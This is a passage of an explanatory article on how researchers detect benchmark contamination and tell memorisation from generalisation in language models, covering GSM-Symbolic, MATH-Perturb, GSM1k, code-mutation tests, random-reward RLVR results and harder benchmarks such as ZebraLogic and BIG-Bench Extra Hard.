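A template replaces the details with variables: "[Items] cost £p for a pack of k. How much do n [items] cost?" The answer is pn/k, and n must be divisible by k so that the packs are whole. New values might produce "Notebooks cost £5 for a pack of four. How much do twenty notebooks cost?", with the answer £25. The solution steps are the same, so a model that can work through them should do about equally well on both versions, while one that has memorised the original should do worse on the new one.

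In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) wrote templates for 100 problems from the GSM8K test set and generated 50 versions of each problem. They tested 25 models on all 5,000 versions, with eight solved examples in each prompt.

GSM-Symbolic also introduces GSM-NoOp, a set of problems with an added clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. For example, if pens come in packs of three for £2, twelve pens cost £8, even if the problem adds that "one pen in each pack is slightly shorter than the others". A model that turns every number into an operation might subtract the four short pens and give the price of eight, £5.33.

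| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names had little effect on the average score, while changing the numbers lowered it more. Most of the drops were modest, and the strongest models' scores barely changed. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered every model's score far more. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis from the total.

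Mirzadeh and colleagues then put eight solved versions of the same problem, without the extra clause, into the prompt. These examples showed every step the models needed. Several models still did no better, though a few weaker ones improved a lot. The researchers concluded that the models were trying to reproduce solution steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

### Edits that break the old method

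A model could pass the notebook version by learning the recipe "divide, then multiply" without learning when it applies. A researcher can detect this by editing the problem slightly so that the recipe fails: "Pens cost £2 for a pack of three, and the shop will not split a pack. How much do thirteen pens cost?" The recipe gives £8.67, the price of four and a third packs, but the correct answer is £10 because the customer has to buy five packs.

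In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to the hardest problems in MATH. Twelve PhD students wrote two edited versions of each of 279 problems. The original method still solves the "simple" version but fails on the "hard" one. Both versions change the text as little as possible but have a different answer from the original, so a model that recites the original answer gets no credit.

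In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and the task is to find the probability that three chosen at random are in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a set order, and each has to sit next to the one who follows. Order now matters, so there are 720 possible choices. The second presenter must sit between the other two, which leaves 10 × 2 = 20 successful choices and an answer of 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard version in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of its mistakes, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

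Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, without letting them run code. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

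Chance cannot explain the drops after hard edits. The score for o1-mini fell by 15.8 points, more than five standard errors if we treat the two sets of 279 problems as independent samples. But the editors aimed to make the hard versions require deeper mathematics, so any solver would lose some marks on them. The scores alone do not separate the effect of this added difficulty from misuse of a familiar method. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed about 40% and 25% of them, respectively, to memorisation. Both percentages are rough because the samples are small.

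The clearest sign of memorisation comes from MetaMath 13B, a much weaker model. Of the 279 original problems, 164 come from MATH's published training set and 115 from its test set. MetaMath 13B solved 32.3% of the training problems, but only 7.3% after a simple edit. On the test problems, it scored 5.2% before the edit and 7.8% after. Simple edits lowered its score only on problems it could legitimately have trained on, as we would expect if it had memorised them, but not if the edits had made the problems harder.

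### A new test matched to an old one

Templated and edited problems stay close to ones a model may have seen. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, instead commissioned a new test, GSM1k, in the style of GSM8K. If nobody had trained on GSM8K, a model should score about the same on both.

This comparison is fair only if the tests are equally hard. Annotators wrote 2,108 new problems without help from a language model, each time looking at three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps and writing one of similar length. A second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded those on which the two disagreed. After a further audit, they removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

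Three checks tested how closely GSM1k matches GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both tests.

The worst models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did worse on the new test at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Models with larger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, which suggests that their training data included some of it. The correlation was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so this exposure probably doesn't fully explain the drops.

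A model can memorise part of a test and still be able to solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points on GSM1k but solved more than half of it. Zhang and colleagues also note that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting. The more plausible explanation is that this model, the largest, was good enough at arithmetic problems that having seen the test made little difference. It seems unlikely that the company cleaned the training data for only one model.

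### Whether the drops show memorisation

GSM-Symbolic attracted the most attention and criticism of these studies. Its 5,000 new versions come from only 100 original problems. Phi-3.5-mini solved 88 of the originals, so the 95% confidence interval for its underlying success rate is roughly 80 to 93%. Its score of 82.1% on the new versions falls inside that interval.

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts) extended this argument to all 25 models. It found no significant difference in performance between the original and resampled problems for 21 of them. Gemma 7B, Phi-2 and an early Mistral 7B did significantly worse on the resampled problems, and Llama 3 8B did significantly better.

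Two of those four results are also doubtful because they may reflect copying errors. In the published score table for GSM-Symbolic, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new problems. The two versions of Gemma 7B also match each other on both figures, yet each pair had different scores on the original problems.

Pooling the models gives a little more evidence of a real drop. Ivanova and colleagues found lower scores on the new versions across seven models, each the largest from its family (p = 0.047). For the smallest model from each family, the p-value was 0.078.

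In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They object that the critics treat each answer as a weighted coin toss, whereas a student who understands a problem will solve it whatever names it uses. Gemma 2 9B sometimes solved a problem but then failed a version with different names.

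Failing renamed versions of problems it had solved shows that the model was unreliable. But a model that makes random slips would also fail some of these, and it would solve some renamed versions of problems it had first got wrong. If the model had memorised the problems, it would do better on average on the original wording than on the variants, so the dispute over memorisation still depends on the averages.

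#### Larger numbers

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again and used a more sensitive test that compares each problem with its own variants. If $p$ is the probability of a correct answer to some version of problem $i$, their statistical model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + u_i$$

where $V$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original, and $u_i$ allows for the difficulty of problem $i$. A negative $\beta_1$ means that the model does worse on new versions. When they tested each language model separately, the change was significant for 8 of the 20.

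They also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, although the original paper said the range had not grown much. Ivanova and colleagues had noticed this in the paper's example template. The original problem involves 62 toys, but the template draws the total from between 100 and 500. They estimated from Phi-3.5-mini's error rate in simple addition that the larger numbers in this one template would lower its score by 4.5 points. Its score actually fell by 5.9 points across all the templates.

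To account for this, Długosz and colleagues added a term for the total size of the numbers in each problem:

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n$$

The sum covers every whole number written in digits in the problem, so γ rises by one when a number gains a digit. With this term included, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. An arithmetic slip is still a failure, but it is not evidence that a model had memorised the original problem.

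The remaining drops had several apparent causes. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a short Python program to do the arithmetic. Gemma 2B's drop disappeared when the prompt told it to list the known quantities before solving. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a mathematics model from Mistral, the researchers found no explanation except that the models were repeating patterns from training. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

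#### Ambiguous clauses

Performance drops sharply on problems with an irrelevant clause, and neither sampling error nor larger numbers can explain the drop. Ivanova and colleagues found that it was significant for every model.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) offers another explanation: many of the added clauses were not clearly irrelevant. People usually mention a detail because it matters, so a solver may reasonably try to use it. If the pen problem said "though last month they cost £1 a pack", a reader might wonder which price to use.

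Apple has not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so the study had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then assessed whether each clause could affect the answer, and judged only 117 to be irrelevant. The study tested GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. With all the clauses, scores fell by about as much as Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. With only the 117 approved clauses, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

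The study tested the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original paper came out, so progress since 2024 can't explain why its drop nearly vanished. Either the ambiguous clauses caused most of the original drop, or the audit happened to keep clauses that were easy to ignore. The audit was also uncertain. GPT-5.5 passed 12% of the clauses and a second auditor, Claude Opus, passed 36%, although the drops were indistinguishable from zero under either standard. A set of 117 problems could miss a drop of a few points, but not one of 30.

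Some of the original failures were on unambiguous problems. In the kiwi problem, the small kiwis clearly still count towards the total. Another problem gives the current prices of school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year and asks what a customer should pay now, but o1-preview used last year's prices. Still, the average drop overstates how often 2024 models misread clear problems. For the three models tested in March 2026, the drop almost disappeared on clear problems.

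### Stricter tests and newer problems for code

A coding benchmark can overstate a model's ability even when every problem is new to the model, because incorrect programs may pass its unit tests. For example, a program meant to return the second-largest distinct value in a list might sort the list and return the second-to-last item. It would pass a test on the list 1, 2, 3, but on 9, 5, 9, 2 it would return 9 instead of 5.

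EvalPlus, which Liu, Xia and colleagues released in 2023, adds tests to catch such errors. It takes inputs written by a language model and makes small changes to them to produce many more. It then compares each program's output with that of a trusted solution. This gave HumanEval's 164 problems about 80 times as many tests. Across 26 models, the largest drop in pass rates under the stricter tests was 19 to 29%, depending on the number of attempts allowed.

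EvalPlus keeps the original prompts but uses stricter tests, so a drop in score shows that the original tests were too lenient. It doesn't show that the model fails on unfamiliar problems, and a model that has memorised a correct solution will still pass.

LiveCodeBench, from Jain, Han and colleagues, uses publication dates to avoid testing models on familiar problems. It keeps collecting new problems from programming contests on sites such as LeetCode and records when each one appeared, so researchers can score a model only on problems published after its training data ends. The 2024 version had 400 problems and results for 52 models. DeepSeek's coding models scored much lower on LeetCode problems published from September 2023 onwards, around the time their training data ended, which suggests they had trained on some of the earlier ones.

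Choosing problems by date ensures only that the exact problems are new. Contest organisers reuse ideas, and later contests may be easier or harder than earlier ones. Newer models also train on more recent data, so the set of safe problems shrinks with each new model. The benchmark therefore needs constant additions, and scores from different periods are hard to compare.

### Changing what a program does

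Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, gave models a program and an input and asked for the output. This tests whether a model can follow code, not whether it can write it. They used three collections of Python programs:

- 112 common list functions, such as sorting and searching, written by GPT-4o. Most models will have seen many programs like these.
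- 100 programs assembled at random from a small language for handling lists, then translated into Python. The commands are ordinary, but so many combinations are possible that any given program is very unlikely to have appeared in training.
- LeetCode solutions, with 184 problems from before the models' training data ended and 190 from after.

They then "mutated" each program with one small change, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or 1 with 0. They kept a mutation only if the program still ran and produced a different output. If several mutations qualified, they chose the one that executed the most similar set of lines to the original, to keep the task about as hard.

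Suppose a program returns the second-largest distinct value in a list by sorting the distinct values and taking the item at position −2. If a mutation changes −2 to −1, the program returns the largest value instead, so its output for the list 9, 5, 9, 2 changes from 5 to 9. A model that follows the code will answer 9, while one that recognises a familiar function and recalls what it usually does will answer 5. Yang and colleagues call this error reversion. It is more informative than a lower score, because a model that simply failed to follow the code would be unlikely to give the original program's output so often.

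The table shows results for five of the ten models they tested, in percent. The last column covers unmutated LeetCode programs.

| Model and release date | Common functions, original → mutated | Reversion on mutated common functions | Random programs, original → mutated | LeetCode, before → after training data ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B, November 2023 | 91.7 → 37.3 | 54.0 | 45.8 → 45.5 | 46.8 → 34.5 |
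| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 100.0 → 80.1 | 16.0 | 91.3 → 93.5 | 91.2 → 89.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, November 2024 | 99.6 → 73.4 | 26.1 | 85.7 → 87.2 | 80.4 → 75.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 100.0 → 98.2 | 0.6 | 97.7 → 98.9 | 99.3 → 99.5 |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | 100.0 → 99.9 | 0.0 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 99.9 → 99.8 |

DeepSeek-Coder was usually right about familiar functions, but after a one-symbol change it still gave the original function's answer more than half the time. Such mutations made no difference on the random programs, which is what we would expect if neither version was familiar. This result also shows that mutated programs are not harder in general. By early 2025, models trained to reason at length made almost no mistakes on any of the collections.

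GPT-4o's LeetCode results show the limits of using publication dates to check for memorisation. Its score fell by only 1.8 points on problems published after its training data ended, but mutating those newer programs lowered its score from 89.4 to 79.6. Yang and colleagues suggest that human programmers keep using the same patterns, so new programs can resemble those in the training data.

In a second experiment, each model was given the original and mutated versions together, unlabelled, and had to choose the one it was more confident about. With common functions, o3-mini chose the original 97% of the time. With random programs, it chose the original about half the time. The mutated common functions were therefore still less familiar to o3-mini than the originals, but it predicted the outputs of both almost perfectly. This is better evidence of generalisation than a high score on a test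 that nobody has checked for familiarity.

The comparison between old and new models isn't perfectly even. The researchers limited DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder to 4,096 tokens per response, because longer responses tended to repeat endlessly, but let the reasoning models write as much as they needed. The test programs were also short. The newer models clearly learned to trace such programs accurately, including unfamiliar ones, but their scores are so close to 100% that the test can't measure how much later models have improved.

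### When random rewards raise scores

Contamination can also mislead researchers who study training methods. In RLVR, a model should improve because correct answers earn rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, 500 problems from MATH, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with correct rewards.

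A researcher who tested a new kind of reward on this model without a random control might have credited the reward with a gain that almost any reward would have produced. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Qwen's gains on MATH-500 mostly did not carry over to AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release. However, AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formulas produce error bars that are too narrow for tests this small.

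#### How random rewards could have any effect

Shao and colleagues used a training algorithm called GRPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, and the algorithm gives each attempt an advantage, $A$, which is positive if its reward was above the group's average and negative if it was below. The algorithm then changes the probability of each token in the attempt to increase

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

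where $\rho$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ in the second term, so the algorithm gains nothing by raising a rewarded token's probability beyond the upper limit.

With random rewards, $A$ is as likely to be positive as negative whatever the model wrote, so without clipping we might expect the changes to cancel out. Clipping restricts increases for unlikely tokens more than for likely ones. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a token that had a 5% probability reaches its limit at 6%. A token that had a 90% probability would reach its limit at 108%, which is impossible, so clipping never restricts its increases. Over many updates, this favours whatever the model already tended to write.

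Qwen2.5-Math often solved problems by writing Python code in its working, even though it could not run the code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, training with spurious rewards raised the share of such solutions from about 65% to more than 90%, and accuracy rose with it. On this account, the training made the model use its best method more often rather than teaching it new mathematics.

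#### Evidence that the model had seen the test

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that contamination was the main cause. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
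| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems from only the first 60% of each question. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the model, the figure was 2.0%. It is very hard to see how it could have done this without having seen MATH-500 in training. This is much stronger evidence of contamination than a lower score on a new test, because difficulty and sampling error could explain a lower score but not correct answers to so many incomplete questions.

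A contaminated test does not prove that contamination caused the gains. To test whether it did, Wu and colleagues generated long arithmetic expressions that could not have appeared in the training data, and trained Qwen2.5-Math on them. Only correct rewards led to steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable. They conclude that this rules out the model's general mathematical strength as the explanation for the gains. But long calculations differ from competition problems in more than novelty. A model that benefits from writing an algebra problem as Python code might gain nothing when the task is already a plain calculation.

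Part of the gain may also come from an unfairly low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the usual chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, greatly reduced the accuracy of the Qwen base models. Much of the apparent improvement from RLVR only brought the model back to the accuracy it had without the template before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model's score with a standard prompt.

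Later work has not settled the question. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked inside the model for layers that switch it from reasoning to recalling memorised answers, but it treated any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of what it set out to explain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found no overlap between its own training data and the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but this is weak evidence about whether the model had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* also describes evidence that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains and that random rewards can help some models outside the Qwen family.

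*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a reason to expect gains without any contamination. It trained a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on prompts of random tokens, either alone or preceded by an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy after 500 steps differed sharply between the two conditions, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Since the prompts contained no real problems, the training could not have taught the model any answers. The study concludes that an instruction can bring out working habits the model already has, and that even random rewards can then reinforce them.

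A run with random rewards is a useful control in any RLVR experiment. If random rewards raise the score about as much as real ones, the experiment has not shown that the real rewards taught the model anything. The gain might come from recalled answers, a better output format or more frequent use of an existing skill. Repeating the comparison on problems published after the base model was trained would help separate recalled answers from the other two causes.

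## Harder prompts and how to tell difficulty from novelty

Researchers also make some tests harder on purpose, often because the best models already score at or near the maximum on an older one. Scores are usually lower on a harder test, and they can be lower even for a model that has generalised perfectly.

Suppose a model gets each step of a price problem right 98% of the time, however unfamiliar the problem is, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. It will solve 98% of one-step problems, 78% of twelve-step problems and 55% of thirty-step problems. The model applies its method equally well throughout, but longer problems give it more chances to make a mistake.

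### Two models with the same drop

In an invented example, post-training included many price problems with percentage discounts, but none with an offer like "every third pack is half price". A researcher writes a harder test around that offer: "Pens cost £2 for a pack of three, and every third pack is half price. How much do thirty-six pens cost?" The customer needs twelve packs, four of them at half price, so the answer is £20.

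Two models each score 90% on easy, familiar problems and 60% on a test with longer, less familiar ones. The 30-point drop could come from either the length or the unfamiliarity.

A control set can separate the two causes. It contains problems that are as hard as the new ones but of a familiar kind, such as the same thirty-six pens with 10% off the total (£21.60). To match the difficulty, the researcher could give both sets to people who have learned both kinds of offer, and adjust the problems until people do equally well on each. If $F$ is the score on easy familiar problems, $C$ the score on the control set and $U$ the score on the new test, then

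$$F - U = (F - C) + (C - U)$$

The first term is the loss from difficulty and the second is the loss from novelty.

| | Easy, familiar | Hard, familiar (control) | Hard, unfamiliar | Lost to difficulty | Lost to novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 63 | 60 | 27 | 3 |
| Model B | 90 | 85 | 60 | 5 | 25 |

Model A does almost as well on the new offer as on a familiar one, but is unreliable on long problems. Model B can solve long problems but does badly when the offer is new, so only Model B has failed to generalise.

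The matching may fail, because problems that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a model. Another control is to train a copy of the model on the new kind of problem. If the copy does well, the problems were not too hard for the model, and the original failed because it lacked that training. Few benchmarks include either control. The hard edits in MATH-Perturb, for instance, increased difficulty and novelty together, because they required deeper mathematics as well as a different method.

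### Four ways to make prompts harder

#### Making the problem bigger

In *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 logic puzzles of different sizes that all follow the same rules. Each has a row of houses, and the solver has to work out from clues who lives in each one, what they drink and so on. In one puzzle with three houses, the cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker, so the milk drinker can't be in the first house. Another clue rules out the second, so Eric, who drinks milk, must live in the third. Arnold is not in the first house, so he must be in the second.

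A puzzle with $N$ houses and $M$ attributes has $(N!)^M$ possible arrangements, which is 216 for three houses and three attributes and about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ for six of each. To make a puzzle, a program starts from a random solution, lists true clues about it, and removes clues as long as the rest still allow only one solution.

The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, by number of possible arrangements. A puzzle counts as solved only if every cell of the grid is right.

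| Model | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o, at least one success in 128 attempts | 99.7 | 92.9 | 49.0 | 7.0 |

Lin and colleagues call this decline the "curse of complexity". Larger puzzles take any solver more work, and the rules never change, so the decline should not be read as a failure to generalise. GPT-4o's results in the second column support this. It usually failed on a single attempt but solved almost all of these puzzles at least once in 128 attempts. Blind guessing would succeed about 10% of the time on the smallest of them and far less often on the rest, so GPT-4o could evidently work through puzzles of this size, though not reliably.

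The models that did best also wrote much more. Two earlier versions of o1 used over 5,000 tokens of reasoning per puzzle on average, compared with about 540 for GPT-4o. These scores date from early 2025, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

#### Replacing each task

BBH, the set of 23 reasoning tasks in the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 suites, was chosen for difficulty. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), its makers kept tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater. By early 2025, the best models scored over 90% on BBH. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced every task with a harder one meant to test a similar ability.

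One old task was to sort words alphabetically. In part of its replacement, the letters p and r swap places in the alphabet, so "rose" comes before "quince" and "quince" before "pear". Another old task was to evaluate expressions such as "not True or False". The researchers tried out their tasks on a reference model, and making the expressions longer had little effect because the model treated them as Python code. They then replaced some of the values with sentences, such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" for "True".

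The new prompts are about six times as long as the old ones, and many require an additional skill, such as learning an invented rule or ignoring distracting details. A drop in scores from BBH to the new test therefore combines the effects of difficulty and novelty. Researchers sometimes treat the two as the same. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) uses the new test to measure transfer to "genuinely out-of-distribution" problems, but mostly describes the test in terms of its difficulty.

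The scoring formula makes the drop look larger still. Kazemi and colleagues combine the 23 accuracies $a_i$, in percent, with a harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{23}{\sum_i 1/(a_i + 1)}$$

This scoring method heavily penalises a model that fails completely at any task. DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 35% across the tasks but had an official score of 6.8, while Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged about 24% and scored 9.8. R1 scored zero on two tasks, and those zeros account for about 60% of the sum in the denominator of its score. The best model, o3-mini, scored 44.8.

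Very hard tests also make small gains difficult to interpret. In *ReSyn* (2026), reinforcement learning on machine-generated reasoning tasks raised the score of a model with roughly 7 billion parameters by about 3 points on this benchmark, to 14.3%. The paper presents this as a sign of generalisation to harder problems. But the starting model scored lower than a program that always gives the most common answer to each task, so some of the gain could come from better guesses.

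#### Selecting demanding requests

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard from prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. They grouped 200,000 prompts into 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then scored each prompt by how many of seven qualities it had, including specificity, complexity and a need for specialist knowledge. The researchers discarded prompts that scored below six and took two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics. An LLM judge compares each response from the model being tested with one from an older GPT-4 model.

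Arena-Hard was designed to tell models apart. It gave clearly different scores to 87.4% of pairs of models, compared with 22.6% for MT-Bench, an earlier chat benchmark. But hard prompts aren't necessarily unfamiliar to the models. Developers also train on conversations with chatbot users, and Arena-Hard's selection of prompts favours technical problems, which are common in post-training.

The judge's scores also depend partly on the length and formatting of answers. Telling Llama 3.1 70B to give more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. When Li and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the same instruction slightly lowered the score, from 41.7 to 39.8.

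#### Rewriting prompts with a model

*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, which has a language model rewrite prompts, mainly to produce training data. Five operations make a prompt harder: adding a constraint, deepening the question, making it more concrete, requiring more reasoning steps, and complicating the input. For example, with added constraints, the blue-sky prompt could ask for an explanation in exactly three sentences and fewer than 50 words, without the word "light". A sixth operation creates a new, rarer prompt in the same field, of similar length and difficulty. The method has separate instructions for difficulty and novelty, but the model may change both when told to change only one.

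Four rounds of rewriting expanded 52,000 instructions to 250,000. A filter removed rewritten prompts if the model's reply was short and contained "sorry", which was taken as a sign that the model had trouble answering. This kept out impossible requests, but it also limited the difficulty to what the rewriting model could handle.

The rules for rewriting prompts also depend on the field. Asking for a faster algorithm makes sense for code but not for conversation, so *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) had the model devise its own rewriting methods. If developers train on prompts made this way and test on others from the same process, the test prompts may be hard, but they are still of a familiar kind.

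### The bias in keeping what a model fails

A quick way to make a test harder is to remove every problem that a particular model gets right, but this is unfair to that model. Suppose two models each solve 700 of 1,000 problems, and their failures are unrelated. If the test keeps only the 300 problems that the first model failed, the first model scores 0% and the second about 70%. A third model, built from the same base as the first, might also fail 200 of those problems and score 33%.

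*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested 18 pretrained models and found that filtering hurt models most when they came from the same pretrained model as the filter. The ranking of models also changed with the choice of filter. Filtering favoured items whose answers human annotators disagreed on. Such items are hard partly because they have no clear answer, so failing them is poor evidence of any weakness.

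Kazemi and colleagues used a milder version of this method. They revised or replaced whole tasks until two Gemini models both scored below 70%, and tried not to tailor the tasks too closely to those models' mistakes. They acknowledge that the choice of models shaped the benchmark. For example, if their reference model had not solved logical expressions with Python, they might have stopped at longer expressions, which would have been too easy for models that use code. They also warn that comparing the reference models with others may be unfair. Their reference reasoning model scored 20.2 against o3-mini's 44.8, and we can't tell from the scores how much of that difference comes from the selection.

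### Training on easy problems to solve hard ones

Some researchers deliberately test models on harder problems than the ones they were trained on. One reason is that people may eventually be unable to check AI systems' work on the hardest problems. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, asked whether training on easy problems, which people can check, would be enough for models to solve hard ones.

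"Easy-to-Hard Generalization" divided the competition problems in MATH into easy (levels 1 to 3) and hard (levels 4 and 5), and used solutions only to the easy ones. Judging a solution is often easier than writing one, so a grader trained on easy problems might still be useful on hard ones. The paper trained reward models to grade each step of a solution, the final answer or both. One use of these graders was to score many generated solutions to a problem, add up the scores for each answer, and choose the answer with the highest total. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on MATH-500 this way.

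The other was to use the grader's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The best 7-billion-parameter model reached 34.0%, slightly above the previous best result of 33.0% from a model trained on all five levels. The scores by difficulty are less impressive:

| 7-billion-parameter model | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on all levels | 51.7 | 13.7 | 31.4 |
| SFT on easy levels | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
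| The same, then reinforcement learning with the grader | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

The percentages imply that about 262 of the 500 problems were hard, so reinforcement learning raised the number of hard problems solved from 39 to 42. Nearly all of the gain was on easy problems. The run included hard questions without their answers, and the grader scored the model's attempts at them, but a DPO run on easy questions alone had identical scores.

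The first row of the table is a control for difficulty. The model did no better on hard problems after SFT that included them than after SFT on easy ones. The low scores on hard problems therefore reflect their difficulty for this model and are weak evidence about whether its training generalised.

The grader helped more with code. Sun, Yu and colleagues trained one on introductory programming problems and had it choose the best of 16 programs from a 34-billion-parameter model. The model's single most likely program solved 6.0% of interview-level problems, while the program the grader chose solved 10.7%. On 100 competition problems, the number solved rose from one to three. These models are now old and weak, but the study is still a useful example of why researchers should report results on easy and hard problems separately.

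### OMEGA's three kinds of generalisation

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a mathematics benchmark that covers three kinds of generalisation and pairs each training set with two tests. One test has problems like those in training, and the other has problems that are unfamiliar in a specified way. Programs generate the problems from 40 templates in areas such as algebra, geometry and logic puzzles, and each template has a setting for complexity.

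Exploratory generalisation means using a known method on a bigger problem. A model might train on counting the rectangles inside an octagon, then be tested on a twelve-sided figure.

**Compositional generalisation** means combining skills learned separately. In one example, the model trains on finding the highest common factor of two whole numbers and on finding the real roots of polynomials. The test is to find the highest common factor of $x^5 + x^3 - x^2 - 1$ and $x^4 - 3x^2 - 4$.

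**Transformative generalisation** means dropping a familiar method for a better one. In one training problem, the task is to count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. The expected method is to count the words with three, two and one c's separately, which gives 40 + 60 + 30 = 130. In the test problem, the task is to count the words of length $n$ that can be made from three different letters, with $n-1$ copies of each. Counting by cases becomes unwieldy, but unlimited copies would give $3^n$ words, and only the three that use one letter $n$ times must be excluded, so the answer is $3^n - 3$.

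#### What reinforcement learning changed

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems for each experiment. These are the changes in percentage points for three of them:

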